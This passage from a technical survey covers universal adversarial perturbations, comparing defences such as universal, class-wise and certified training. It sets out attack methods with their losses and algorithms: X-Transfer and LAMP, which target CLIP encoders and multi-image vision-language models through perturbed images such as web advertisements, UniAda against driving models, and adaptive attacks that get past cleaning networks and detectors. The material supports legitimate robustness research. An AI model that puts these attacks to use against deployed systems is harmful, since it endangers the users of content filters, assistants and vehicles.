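An obvious defence is to train a model on images that contain the perturbations that fool it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this on VGG-F, an ImageNet network that their DeepFool-based algorithm fooled on 93.7% of validation images at ε = 10. They computed ten universal perturbations, added a randomly chosen one to about half of the training images, and trained the network for five more epochs. When they ran their algorithm again on the fine-tuned network, the new perturbation still had a fooling ratio of 76.2%. After a second round, with ten new perturbations and five more epochs, the ratio was 80.0%, and further rounds never brought it below 76.2%.

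Even 76.2% may flatter the defence, because stochastic PGD usually finds stronger patterns than the algorithm used for this test.

### Why a fixed pool fails

The pool stays the same while the network's parameters change, so the network can lower its training loss by becoming robust to those ten patterns. This gives it little protection against others. Many others exist, as the five nearly perpendicular GoogLeNet patterns showed, and an attacker who computes a new pattern after training has no reason to use one from the pool. Mummadi and colleagues likewise suspect that the model overfits to a fixed set of perturbations.

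Training on a growing pool of perturbations has much the same weakness as training on a fixed pool. A defence by Julien Pérolat and colleagues adds one new universal perturbation to the pool in every epoch and trains on perturbations drawn from all those collected so far. Mummadi and colleagues ran this method and the fixed-pool method on CIFAR-10. At the same accuracy on clean images, both were less robust to stochastic PGD than ordinary per-input adversarial training. They were also much slower, taking 3,840 and 3,118 seconds per epoch compared with 189, because they compute their perturbations with the DeepFool-based algorithm.

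### Universal adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues update the pattern throughout training, so that it keeps pace with the network. Their objective is

minimise over θ: the maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of [ the average of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

This is the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues with the maximum moved outside the average. A strong universal perturbation takes hundreds of updates to compute from scratch, which is far too slow to repeat for every batch. The algorithm therefore keeps δ from one batch to the next and changes it only once per batch:

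```
initialise the parameters θ and the perturbation δ
for each epoch:
    for each batch B:
        g ← average gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ over B
        θ ← θ moved to lower the loss, using g and momentum
        h ← average gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to δ over B
        δ ← clip(δ + ε · sign(h)) to the range from −ε to ε
return θ
```

The program first trains the network on images with the current perturbation added. It then computes a second gradient using the updated network and adjusts the perturbation to increase the loss again.

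Each training update to δ uses a step of the full ε, whereas the attack on a finished model uses steps of 1. If δ starts at zero and ε is 8, every coordinate is always −8, 0 or 8. Two updates in the same direction take a coordinate to that end of its range wherever it started, so δ depends mostly on the last few batches. This would weaken an attack on a fixed network, but it is useful in training because the weights have changed since gradients from a thousand batches ago were computed.

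Each batch requires two backward passes, so training takes about twice as long as usual. Per-input adversarial training with seven PGD steps needs eight passes, seven for the perturbations and one for the parameters, which is why Shafahi and colleagues say it takes four times as much computation as their method.

The faster version needs only one pass. Once backpropagation has reached the first layer, computing the gradient for the input takes little further work, so the program can compute g and h together and update θ and δ at the same time. The only change is that h now comes from the network as it was before θ was updated. Shafahi and colleagues expected this to matter little, since a universal pattern should not depend much on the order of the updates. This version takes almost the same amount of computation as ordinary training.

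The rule for updating δ affects how strongly it attacks the network during training. Shafahi and colleagues compared the network's accuracy just before and just after each update of δ. When the updates used the sign of the gradient, accuracy dropped visibly. When they used the raw gradient, the two accuracy curves coincided, so δ was hardly attacking the network and training was close to ordinary training. Anyone who reimplements the method can make the same check.

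### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table gives the accuracy of Wide-ResNet models on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8. For the universal attack, Shafahi and colleagues computed a new perturbation on each trained model.

| Training | Clean images | Universal attack | Per-input PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Per-input, one sign step | 91.42% | 51.0% | 0.0% |
| Per-input, 7-step PGD | 87.25% | 86.1% | 45.8% |
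| Universal | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.21% |
| Universal, cheaper version | 93.5% | 86.1% | – |

Under the universal attack, the universally trained model is 5.7 percentage points more accurate than the one trained with per-input PGD. This lead comes entirely from its higher accuracy on clean images, since the attack lowers its accuracy by 1.7 points and that of the PGD-trained model by only 1.15. Per-input training protects very well against universal perturbations, as expected from the inequality between shared and per-input maxima, but it also reduces clean accuracy to provide protection that may be unnecessary.

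In the last column, per-input PGD reduces the universally trained model's accuracy to 17.21%. The model trained with single sign steps took similar computation and scored 0.0%, so universal training does better, but the model is still far from safe. The result also depends on how training updates δ. With Adam instead of sign steps, the model did about as well against universal perturbations (91.6%), but its accuracy under per-input PGD was only 2.57%. Robustness to universal perturbations is therefore weak evidence of robustness to per-input attacks, even when comparing two models trained in nearly the same way.

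Training models to withstand universal perturbations is harder on ImageNet. Shafahi and colleagues trained AlexNet with ε = 10, a bound at which they knew of no ImageNet model that could resist untargeted per-input attacks.

| AlexNet training | Clean images | Universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 56.4% | 3.9% |
| Universal | 49.5% | 42.0% |
| Universal, cheaper version | 48.4% | 28.3% |

Universal training lowers AlexNet's accuracy on clean images by 6.9 points and recovers most of the accuracy lost to the attack. The faster version is a worse trade-off here than on CIFAR-10, since it halves the training time but lowers accuracy under attack by 13.7 points compared with full universal training. Shafahi and colleagues also report 74.43% accuracy for a universally trained ResNet-101, against 7.23% for a naturally trained one under attack. They give no separate clean accuracy for the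 universally trained model, so it is unknown how much the defence reduces clean accuracy on this larger network.

Mummadi and colleagues doubt that a perturbation updated by one step per batch can stay effective as the network changes. If it can't, the network trains against a weak attack. The version that needs less computation is less accurate under attack on both data sets, which is consistent with this concern, although the comparison does not test it directly.

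### Sharing a perturbation within a group

Mummadi and colleagues compute new perturbations for every batch and keep the cost down by sharing each one among a limited group of images. In their method, shared adversarial training, each batch goes through these steps:

1. Split the batch of 128 images into groups of s images.
2. Give each group its own perturbation, starting from random values within ±ε.
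3. Average the gradients within each group, move the group's perturbation by ε/2 along the sign of the average, and clip it. Do this four times.
4. Update the network on a weighted sum of the loss on the perturbed images and the loss on clean ones.

With s = 1, this is per-input adversarial training, and with s = 64, each batch has two perturbations. The amount of computation is the same for any s, because the program computes one gradient per image in every step, whether or not it then averages them.

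Larger groups bring the training loss closer to the universal loss. If a group of 64 is split into two halves, the attacker could still give both halves the perturbation of the whole group, so the best separate perturbations do at least as much damage. The worst-case loss therefore falls or stays the same each time the group size doubles, but it never drops below the universal loss. Training on groups of 64 still guards against everything a universal attacker can do, provided that PGD finds nearly the best perturbation for each group. It also wastes less effort than training on smaller groups on attacks that no universal attacker could carry out.

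The next table shows how group size affects a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 and equal weight on clean and perturbed images. Robustness is again the ε needed to produce a 75% error rate. The undefended network had a robustness of 14.9 and a clean accuracy of 93.25%.

| Group size | Clean accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.44% | 42.3 |
| 8 | 90.11% | 36.6 |
| 64 | 91.99% | 29.9 |

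At a fixed training ε, larger groups preserve clean accuracy but reduce robustness somewhat. It is fairer to compare models at equal clean accuracy, because larger groups allow a larger training ε at the same accuracy. At about 90% accuracy, the best robustness was 38.1 for single images, 37.1 for groups of 8 and 44.1 for groups of 64. With groups of 64, robustness could also rise from 14.9 to 22.7 without reducing clean accuracy.

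These robustness values are quite noisy. For single images with equal weights, training at ε = 18, 22 and 26 gave values of 55.8, 93.3 and 63.8, although clean accuracy changed steadily. Each value comes from only 512 test images. The value of 44.1 is also the best result from several similar settings, and two neighbouring settings with slightly higher clean accuracy reached only 37.6 and 39.1. The advantage of large groups on CIFAR-10 is plausible but may be smaller than six units.

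On 200 ImageNet classes, the benefit of training with groups of 32 images instead of single images depended on how much clean accuracy was given up. The undefended network had an accuracy of 77.57% and a robustness of 8.4. At about 75% accuracy, both methods gave nearly the same robustness, near 20. At about 70%, groups of 32 reached 28.9, while no single-image model with at least that accuracy exceeded 23.9.

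The clearest evidence that the two kinds of robustness can conflict comes from semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of a street scene. Mummadi and colleagues trained two models to about the same performance on clean images, one with per-input perturbations and one with perturbations each shared by five images. They then searched for the smallest ε at which an attack could make the network output a chosen false scene in at least 95% of pixels.

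| Training | Per-input attack | Universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Per-input | 11 | 62.5 |
| Shared, groups of five | 5.9 | 111.7 |
| None | – | 19.9 |

Each method worked better against the type of attack used in its training. The proposed explanation is that a per-input perturbation can both add structure from the false scene and weaken real edges, while a universal perturbation can only add structure, because the attacker does not know where the edges will be. Shared training therefore teaches the network to resist added structure but does little to protect it against weakened edges.

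The two models also used different training ε, 8 for per-input and 30 for shared training, to equalise their performance on clean images. Part of the difference between the models therefore comes from the larger bound that sharing allowed.

### One perturbation per class

A single pattern does not affect all classes equally. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, attacked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with one pattern, and accuracy fell in every class except "bird". Training on a pattern that pushes images towards "bird" does not train the network to resist attacks on bird images. When they computed a separate pattern for each class, accuracy dropped to around 10% or less in all ten.

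Their training method therefore keeps one perturbation per class. Each training image receives the perturbation for its true class, and a single backward pass provides the gradients for the network and all the perturbations, as in the less computationally intensive version of universal training. The perturbations serve only to make training more varied, and an attacker could not use them in the same way without knowing each image's true class.

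The network probably does not learn to read the class from the pattern. A pattern that helped the network would lower the loss, so the next updates to the pattern would change it. The network's high accuracy on clean images, which carry no pattern, is further evidence that it does not rely on one.

The table shows the accuracy of Wide-ResNets on clean images and under a universal attack.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
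|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 96.2% | 20.2% | 81.9% | 5.4% |
| Per-input PGD | 86.8% | 86.1% | 60.5% | 59.8% |
| Universal | 94.4% | 89.8% | 76.0% | 71.8% |
| Class-wise universal | 94.9% | 94.8% | 77.1% | 74.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack lowers the class-wise model's accuracy by only 0.1 points, but a stronger attack might find more weaknesses, so Benz and colleagues go too far in calling the model almost immune. Their attack left the undefended network at 20.2% accuracy, while the attack of Shafahi and colleagues brought a similar network down to 9.2%, so the figures in the two papers are not directly comparable. On a set of ten ImageNet classes, the attack was weaker still and left an undefended Wide-ResNet at 49.6%. Within each experiment, however, all the models faced the same attack, and the class-wise model consistently did better than the universally trained one. The size of its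 lead is somewhat uncertain because the original code for universal training was not public and Benz and colleagues had to write their own version.

In the CIFAR-100 comparison, per-input PGD training lowers clean accuracy from 81.9% to 60.5%. The class-wise model is more accurate under attack than the PGD-trained model is on clean images.

### Proving a minimum accuracy

Every figure so far comes from a particular attack. Certified training instead aims to prove that no perturbation within the bound can do more than a given amount of damage. The usual technique replaces each pixel value with the interval it could lie in and carries the intervals through the network. With ε = 8, two pixels with values 100 and 50 become 92 to 108 and 42 to 58. A unit that computes twice the first minus the second then lies between 126 and 174. If the lowest possible final score of the correct class is above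 the highest possible final score of every other class, no perturbation within the bound can change the label. The intervals are usually wider than the range of values that can occur, because the calculation treats values that vary together as independent, so many safe images fail the test.

Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, adapted this to shared perturbations. Their method, CITRUS, computes an adversarial perturbation for every image in a small batch. It adds to each image the perturbations of the other images, and trains the network so that interval bounds over a small box around each result give the right label. It leaves out the image's own perturbation because a perturbation that fools only one image is of no use to a universal attacker. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8, including the image's own perturbation reduced clean accuracy from 63.12%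 to 50.24% and raised certified accuracy only from 39.88% to 40.06%.

Certified accuracy here is a lower bound on average accuracy over the test set when each group of five images shares the worst possible perturbation for that group. The bound also holds for universal perturbations, because an attacker who must use one pattern for the whole test set can do no more damage than one who can choose a new pattern for every five images.

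| CIFAR-10 training, ε = 8 | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Per-input PGD | 87.25% | 0.0% |
| Universal | 94.28% | 0.87% |
| Class-wise universal | 94.91% | 1.51% |
| SABR, certified per-input training | 52.38% | 41.57% |
| CITRUS | 63.12% | 39.88% |

The universally trained model's certified accuracy of 0.87% means that the verifier could prove almost nothing about its robustness, not that some pattern fools it on 99% of images. Shafahi and colleagues' attack left a model trained in this way at 91.6% accuracy, so its true worst-case accuracy lies between 0.87% and about 91.6%. An evaluator who needs a guarantee has to accept the much lower clean accuracy of CITRUS or SABR. CITRUS's clean accuracy is nearly 11 points higher than SABR's, and its certified accuracy is less than 2 points lower.

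### Detecting or removing the pattern

Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and add components before or alongside it. Naveed Akhtar, Jian Liu and Ajmal Mian proposed a network that cleans each image before classification, and trained it on universal perturbations computed for the classifier. Yibin Ruan and Jiazhu Dai proposed additional "shadow" classifiers that identify perturbed images so that the system can reject them. Both approaches make the system larger and slower to run.

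They also have a more serious weakness, which both Shafahi and colleagues and Mummadi and colleagues point out. The designers assume an attacker who does not know about the defence. If R is the cleaning network, an attacker who knows R can include it in the objective:

maximise over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: the average of L(θ, R(x + δ), y)

Because the cleaning network is a neural network, the attacker can backpropagate through it and run the PGD loop as before. Against a detector, the attacker can subtract a multiple of the detector's score from the objective, which favours patterns that fool the classifier and avoid detection. Shafahi and colleagues note that earlier work had already shown that an informed attacker can easily get past defences of this type with per-input attacks. Universal perturbations have far less freedom, so some cleaning networks may still withstand them, but the designer has to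 show that they do.

An adaptive attack, computed with full knowledge of the defence, is the appropriate test for trained defences as well. A pattern computed on a model before fine-tuning tests only whether the model has learned to resist that pattern, as the VGG-F experiment showed.

### A defence from 2025 and its adaptive test

Democratic Training, by Sun and colleagues, shows how much an adaptive attack can change a defence's measured robustness. The method builds on their finding that universal perturbations lower the entropy in deep layers, and it repairs a trained model without needing any universal perturbations. For each clean image, a PGD loop searches within ±ε for a change that lowers the entropy of a deep layer. Fine-tuning then teaches the network to classify both the clean and the low-entropy version correctly. The method needs at most 5% of the training data and took 19 minutes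 per model on average.

Sun and colleagues tested repaired networks against targeted perturbations, mostly with ε = 10. Across seven convolutional networks, repair reduced the average share of images moved to the target class from 79.4% to 2.8% and raised accuracy under attack from 12.6% to 69.3%. Clean accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points. However, the attack results are for perturbations computed on the original networks. For six of the networks, they also computed new perturbations on the repaired versions.

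| Average over six networks | Moved to the target class | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 77.0% | 12.1% |
| After the repair, old patterns | 2.6% | 66.5% |
| After the repair, new patterns | 23.6% | 48.6% |

The repair still helps considerably, but the adaptive attack succeeds about nine times as often as the old patterns. Results also vary widely between networks. New patterns moved 5.8% of images to the target class on GoogLeNet and 40.9% on a ShuffleNet trained on the Caltech101 image collection. Clean accuracy averages roughly 79% after the repair, so a single new pattern lowers accuracy by about 30 points. An untargeted attack might lower it more because it is optimised directly for that purpose.

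Measured robustness also depends on the attack. On the repaired ResNet-50, new patterns from stochastic PGD moved 16.5% of images to the target class, compared with 11.5% for the attack used in the table and 1.1% for a method that trains a generator network. Reporting only the generator-based attack would have greatly overstated the model's robustness.

Sun and colleagues also tested attacks designed to keep the entropy at its normal level, and fewer than 1% of images moved to the target class. These attacks target the defence's central idea, but the patterns appear to have been computed on the original network. With the entropy term switched off, their success rate on the repaired network is 0.1%, as one would expect if they were computed on the original, whereas patterns computed on the repaired network reach 11.5%. A better test would combine the entropy term with gradients from the repaired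 network.

The paper also compares other defences against the same kind of attack. Two methods that limit the size of a network's internal features hardly worked, and more than half of the images were still classified as the target. Selective feature regeneration, which inserts extra layers to repair vulnerable features, cut the attack's success rate to 1.1% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points, but accuracy under attack was only 46.8%. Fine-tuning on ten precomputed patterns for a known target left a success rate of 22.3%, which is further evidence against training on a fixed pool of patterns.

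Per-input adversarial training performed poorly in Sun and colleagues' comparison. Untargeted PGD training gave 29.5% accuracy under attack and reduced clean accuracy by 16.8 points. This conflicts with the 86.1% that both Shafahi and colleagues and Benz and colleagues measured for PGD-trained models on CIFAR-10. The difference is probably due to the small training budget, since Sun and colleagues fine-tuned on no more than 5% of the data and used the same number of attack steps as in their own method. Their result is relevant to repairing a finished model quickly, but it does not show that full adversarial training fails.

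Two other methods, TRADES and DensePure, seem to reach about 80% accuracy under attack. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness, while DensePure denoises each image several times and takes a majority vote. They reportedly lower clean accuracy by 11.0 and 12.1 points, respectively. For the six networks in the comparison, that would mean a clean accuracy of about 70%, below the reported accuracy under attack. These two rows probably refer to different models, so they should not be ranked against the rest.

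Attacks have also improved since most of these defences appeared. Shafahi and colleagues tested their models with stochastic PGD and the DeepFool-based algorithm. SGA and the DM-UAP method of Zhang and colleagues are stronger on undefended networks, so the published robustness figures for universal training are best read as upper limits until someone runs these attacks on the hardened models. Sun and colleagues included SGA, but only with perturbations computed before the repair. They tested only convolutional networks and left transformers to future work.

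### Choosing between per-input and universal training

The choice between universal, class-wise and per-input adversarial training depends mainly on what the attacker knows when fixing the perturbation. Universal or class-wise training fits attacks in which the pattern must be chosen before any image is captured, such as a transparent sticker placed on a camera. If the attacker can instead optimise the perturbation for a particular image, as when uploading an edited photograph to a content filter, only per-input training addresses the threat directly. Xu and Singh warn that a model hardened only against universal perturbations can give a false sense of security where per-input attacks are feasible.

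Many systems face both threats, and the CIFAR-10 results of Shafahi and colleagues allow a rough calculation. Suppose that a share q of the inputs carries a per-input perturbation and the rest are clean. The expected accuracy is

- 87.25 − 41.45q for the PGD-trained model;
- 93.5 − 76.3q for the universally trained model.

The two are equal at q = 0.18, so universal training gives fewer errors overall if less than about 18% of inputs face a per-input attack. If the other inputs all carry a universal perturbation instead of being clean, the break-even point is 0.17. This calculation counts every error equally, but an error chosen by an attacker may do far more harm than an ordinary one. If a successful attack is ten times as harmful as a mistake on a clean image, the break-even share drops to about 2%.

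Robustness also depends on the attacker's access to the model. Under per-input perturbations computed on a naturally trained surrogate, the universally trained model kept 90.0% accuracy and the PGD-trained model 84.1%, so universal training was better even against this per-input attack. But when the surrogate was PGD-trained, the universally trained model's accuracy fell to 70.4%. Its advantage holds only if the attacker's surrogate has not been adversarially trained.

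The size of the bound can determine which kind of adversarial training is practical. Training against either universal or per-input perturbations is practical at ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, but at ε = 10 on ImageNet, Shafahi and colleagues could train a model only against universal perturbations. Universal training does not protect adequately against per-input attacks, so where attacks of that size are a realistic threat, the system needs protection outside the model, such as restricting who can submit inputs.

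## Universal perturbations for vision-language, driving and audio models

In classification, every input has one label, so the attacker's loss and the measure of success are obvious. Many models return something else, such as a list of numbers from an image encoder, a sentence from a captioning model, or a steering angle from a driving model. The shared gradient step and the clip of stochastic PGD hardly change for these models, as Lee and colleagues showed on a diffusion model, but the attack needs a different loss and a replacement for the fooling ratio.

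### Encoders that match images with text

CLIP has an image encoder f and a text encoder g, which turn images and sentences into embeddings, lists of numbers of the same length. Training raises the cosine similarity between the embeddings of an image and its caption, and lowers it for other captions. To classify an image, a user writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the description whose embedding is most similar to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because the encoder needs no training on those classes.

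If each image xᵢ has a matching text tᵢ, the attacker can lower their average similarity:

minimise over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: (1/N) × Σ cos( f(xᵢ + δ), g(tᵢ) )

Like the cosine loss for classifiers, this loss needs no cap, but it is only a rough guide to the damage. In a three-dimensional example, the embedding of "dog" is (1, 0, 0), that of "cat" is (0, 1, 0), and that of a photograph of a dog is (0.80, 0.50, 0.33). A perturbation that moves the photograph to (0.40, 0.20, 0.89) halves its similarity to "dog", but "dog" is still the better match. A perturbation that moves it to (0.60, 0.70, 0.39) reduces that similarity by only a quarter but changes the label to "cat". An evaluator therefore has to measure performance on the task itself.

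*X-Transfer Attacks* uses a variant that needs no captions. It lowers the similarity between the embeddings of the perturbed image and the clean one, cos( f(x + δ), f(x) ). At δ = 0 the embeddings are identical and their similarity is at its maximum, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent cannot move from that point. The published algorithm starts from random values. For a targeted attack, the method raises the similarity between the perturbed image and a sentence the attacker chooses.

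The main idea of X-Transfer is to use many surrogate encoders without running all of them at every step. From a pool of 16, 32 or 64 encoders, the program selects 4, 8 or 16 for each batch, averages their losses, takes a sign step of 0.5 and clips δ to ±12, both on the 0 to 255 scale. It selects the encoders with the highest values of

Rᵢ + √( 2 ln n / nᵢ )

where Rᵢ is a running average of the loss on encoder i, nᵢ is the number of times the program has selected that encoder, and n is the total number of selections. A high Rᵢ means that the pattern does not yet fool the encoder well. The second term gives encoders that the program has seldom used another chance.

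### How far the X-Transfer pattern carries

The attacker has full access to the encoders in the pool but none to the nine CLIP encoders used for testing. The researchers computed each pattern on ImageNet photographs and tested it on ImageNet and seven other data sets. The success rate is the relative fall in the score, so a drop in accuracy from 80% to 20% counts as 75%. Averaged over the data sets and encoders, the success rate was 48.4% with one surrogate encoder, 69.2% with the pool of 16, 73.6% with 32 and 75.6% with 64. The best earlier pattern in the comparison reached 51.6%.

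Success on individual data sets ranged from 57.1% to 97.8% with the largest pool, partly because the measure has a ceiling that depends on the number of classes. A model that guesses among ten classes is still right 10% of the time, which gives an attack success rate of 89% if its clean accuracy was 90%. The 87.6% on CIFAR-10 may therefore mean that the encoders were close to guessing. The main results compare X-Transfer with other universal patterns but not with random noise of the same size.

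Most of the gain comes from the variety of surrogates. Choosing encoders at random from the pool of 16 gave a success rate of 66.9%, against 69.2% with the selection rule. The loss matters more than the rule, since substituting a more specialised loss from an earlier attack on CLIP, with the same pool and rule, reduced success to 48.2%. The choice of photographs made a smaller difference, and a pattern computed on the MS-COCO collection reached 65.4%. Patterns from transformer encoders carried over to convolutional encoders, but patterns from convolutional encoders worked poorly against transformers.

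Large vision-language models often use a CLIP encoder to pass image information to a language model. The researchers tested the same patterns on four open models of this kind, again without access to their encoders. They scored answers by accuracy and captions by CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches human-written ones. The table gives the relative drop in score for the pattern from the pool of 64.

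| Model | Captions, MS-COCO | Captions, Flickr30k | Questions, OK-VQA | Questions, VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-3B | 53.3% | 46.8% | 28.3% | 41.7% |
| LLaVA-7B | 29.6% | 24.7% | 31.5% | 40.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 28.6% | 25.7% | 17.6% | 4.0% |
| BLIP2 | 64.1% | 52.8% | 53.7% | 67.3% |

The average is 38%, about half the figure for the encoders alone. MiniGPT-4 and BLIP2 have the same type of image encoder, but the pattern did about three times as much damage to BLIP2. The two systems differ in their language models and in image resolution, so an evaluator cannot predict how badly a whole system will fail from the vulnerability of its encoder alone.

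### Models that read several images

A model that answers in words produces one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Let P be the probability of the next correct token, given the images, the question and the correct answer so far. The classification attack extends directly to this setting by maximising the average of −log P. However, tokens that are already very unlikely then dominate the gradient, the same weakness described for the uncapped cross-entropy.

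*LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) instead minimises the average of −log(1 − P), where P is the probability the model gives the correct token. The slope of this loss with respect to the correct token's score is P, so a token with a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.9 and one with a probability of 0.01 contributes only 0.01. The attack needs no cap because it concentrates on the tokens that the model still gets right.

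LAMP targets models that read several images together with a question, when the attacker controls only some of the images, such as two advertisements on a web page. The attack learns two patterns, adds each to a different image, and leaves the other images clean. It adds four terms to the loss on the answer. Most of them concern attention, the weights that determine how much information each token takes from every other token.

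1. The hidden-state term lowers the cosine similarity between the model's internal activations with and without the patterns.
2. The attention term increases the distance between the attention weights in those two cases. For every row of clean weights it finds the nearest row of perturbed weights, does the same in the other direction, and uses one of the largest of these distances. An average could hide a large change in a few rows.
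3. The "contagious" term increases the attention that clean images and text pay to the perturbed images.
4. The index term reduces the attention that image tokens pay to labels such as "image 1", so that the patterns depend less on their position.

The total is a weighted sum, with weights of 1.2 for the last two terms and 1 for the others. Ishmam and colleagues computed the patterns on one open model, Mantis-CLIP, with full access to its gradients. They trained for 20 epochs on 17,000 examples with a bound of 12/255, using the AdamW optimiser instead of sign steps. They then tested the patterns on Mantis-CLIP and six models the attack had no access to, using five sets of questions. Three of these sets were also held out from Mantis's own training.

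The next table shows the share of wrong answers from Mantis-CLIP.

| Test set | Questions | X-Transfer pattern | LAMP, answer term only | LAMP, all five terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mantis-Eval | 217 | 52.8% | 59.6% | 73.4% |
| NLVR2 | 6,967 | 22.4% | 30.7% | 52.7% |
| BLINK | 1,901 | 62.2% | 64.7% | 84.5% |
| Q-Bench | 1,000 | 40.9% | 52.8% | 71.4% |
| MVBench | 4,000 | 57.1% | 61.8% | 77.7% |

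The four extra terms add 18 percentage points on average, far more than the uncertainty from the number of questions. It is harder to tell how much of each success rate the attack caused, because Ishmam and colleagues count any wrong answer as a success and compare LAMP with other attacks but not with clean images or random noise. If a model gets 40% of the questions wrong without any attack, the attack would already have a 40% success rate. NLVR2 asks whether a statement about two photographs is true, so a model that guessed would be wrong half the time, close to the 52.7% under LAMP.

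The results on the other models make this problem more pressing. Averaged over the five test sets, LAMP scored 71.9% on Mantis-CLIP, the model it was optimised on, and between 71.9% and 79.9% on the six models it had no access to. An attack normally works best on the model it was optimised on. The strongest earlier attacks also scored higher on Qwen-VL-Chat (64.4%) than on Mantis-CLIP (51.5%), which suggests that Qwen-VL-Chat makes more mistakes on these questions anyway. LAMP's lead over earlier attacks, 19.5 points on average, is therefore better evidence than its success rates.

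### The number and position of perturbed images

On Mantis-Eval, success rose markedly when Ishmam and colleagues perturbed two images instead of one, but very little more when they perturbed more than two. They attribute this to the contagious term, which lets two perturbed images disturb the processing of the clean ones. The evidence for that term is uneven. In one comparison, removing it lowers success on Mantis-Eval from 73.4% to 70.3%, but another passage reports 61.1% without it. On the larger sets NLVR2 and BLINK, removing it lowers success by 3.4 and 2.2 points.

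The patterns worked best on the first two images, slightly less well on the last two, and least well on the first and the last. The advantage of the front positions fits the fact that information in these language models passes only from earlier tokens to later ones. A perturbed image can therefore affect the clean images after it but not those before it. However, the patterns worked almost as well at the end, where they could not affect any clean image. The question comes after all the images, so perturbed images in any position can affect how the model processes it, which may account for much of the patterns' effect.

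Ishmam and colleagues also report success rates of about 70% against two defences designed to stop attackers who send a model many trial queries. A finished universal pattern needs no such queries, so these defences are a poor test of it. The comparison with rival attacks is also unreliable, because the paper attributes the same two figures, 56.33% and 20.21%, to one rival in the main text and to X-Transfer in the appendix.

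Some universal attacks on models that write text have no small l-infinity bound. For example, Parekh (2026), in *CaptionFool*, altered 7 of an image's 577 patches and obtained the attacker's chosen captions in 94% to 96% of cases.

### Driving models with several outputs

An end-to-end driving model takes a camera frame and returns numbers, such as a steering angle and an acceleration. There is no boundary to cross, so an attack succeeds by degrees. Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, a different group from the one behind DM-UAP, look for one pattern that shifts both outputs on every frame of a video. For output i, they minimise

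Lᵢ = (1/β) × exp( −dᵢ × [ mᵢ(x + δ) − mᵢ(x) ] / β )

Here mᵢ(x) is the model's prediction for the clean frame, dᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on which way the attacker wants to move that prediction, and β is 2. The loss falls and flattens as the prediction moves in the chosen direction, so frames that the pattern already affects strongly have less influence on the next step. This effect is small for the deflections involved. If steering is measured in radians, a frame deflected by 29 degrees still has 78% of the influence of an unaffected one.

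The losses for steering and acceleration then need weights. With equal weights, the output with the larger gradient can take over the pattern. UniAda adjusts the weights during the run in four steps:

1. Compute the average length of each output's weighted gradient over the batch.
2. Divide each output's current loss by its initial loss, and divide the result by the average of these ratios over the outputs.
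3. Multiply the average gradient length by the tenth power of that number to get a target length for each output.
4. Change each weight a little to bring the gradient length nearer to its target, then rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.

Suppose the weighted gradients have lengths 0.5 for steering and 1.5 for acceleration, and the losses have fallen to 90% and 70% of their initial values. The average length is 1. The relative ratios are 1.125 and 0.875, and their tenth powers give target lengths of about 3.2 and 0.26. The steering gradient is far shorter than its target and the acceleration gradient is far longer, so steering gains weight.

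The rest of the algorithm is close to stochastic PGD. It averages the gradient over batches of five frames and clips δ to ±ε, but it steps along the gradient itself instead of its sign. The attacker has full access to the model. Zhang and colleagues used seven videos from the CARLA driving simulator with ε = 2 and seven recordings of real roads with ε = 5, both on the 0 to 255 scale. The table shows the average shift in the intended direction, measured from the model's prediction on the clean frame.

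| Model | Videos | Steering, adjusted weights | Steering, equal weights | Speed, adjusted weights | Speed, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS | Simulated | 29.2° | 22.2° | 22.3 km/h | 21.9 km/h |
| CILR | Simulated | 25.6° | 22.6° | 19.6 km/h | 17.4 km/h |
| MotionTransformer | Real | 3.54° | 3.08° | 11.0 km/h | 1.13 km/h |

The attack shifted steering by more than 3.5 degrees in 96.3% of frames on CILRS and 33.5% on MotionTransformer, even though the bound was larger for MotionTransformer. MotionTransformer also receives information about the motion between frames, which the attack did not perturb, so the smaller effect does not show that real footage is harder to attack than simulated footage.

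These are large changes for such small bounds, but Zhang and colleagues computed each pattern on the frames of one video and measured it on the same frames. The videos have between 15 and 66 frames. The experiment shows that one pattern can affect a whole short scene that the attacker has in advance, but it does not test whether the pattern would work on other scenes.

The tests were also offline, even those with simulated videos. The models made predictions for recorded frames, and these predictions did not control a real or simulated car. On a road, a steering error changes the frames the camera records next, so errors could accumulate or the model could correct them.

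The study has no random-noise control, but its test of the fast gradient sign method is a partial substitute. That method changes nearly every pixel by the full ε, yet it shifted the steering of CILRS by only 1.0 degree. Other comparisons suggest that the competing attacks were weak. An iterative attack that computed a separate perturbation for every frame shifted steering by 16.6 degrees, compared with 29.2 degrees for the shared pattern, although a well-optimised per-input attack should do at least as well as a shared one. A version of UniAda that attacked steering alone reached only 23.7 degrees. It could have used the pattern from the joint attack, so its search must have missed the best pattern.

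Physical attacks on driving models usually take a different form, such as visible patches. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025) tested patches on roadside advertisements in closed-loop CARLA simulations and found that they kept most of their effect on models other than the one used to design them.

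### What the bound means for sound

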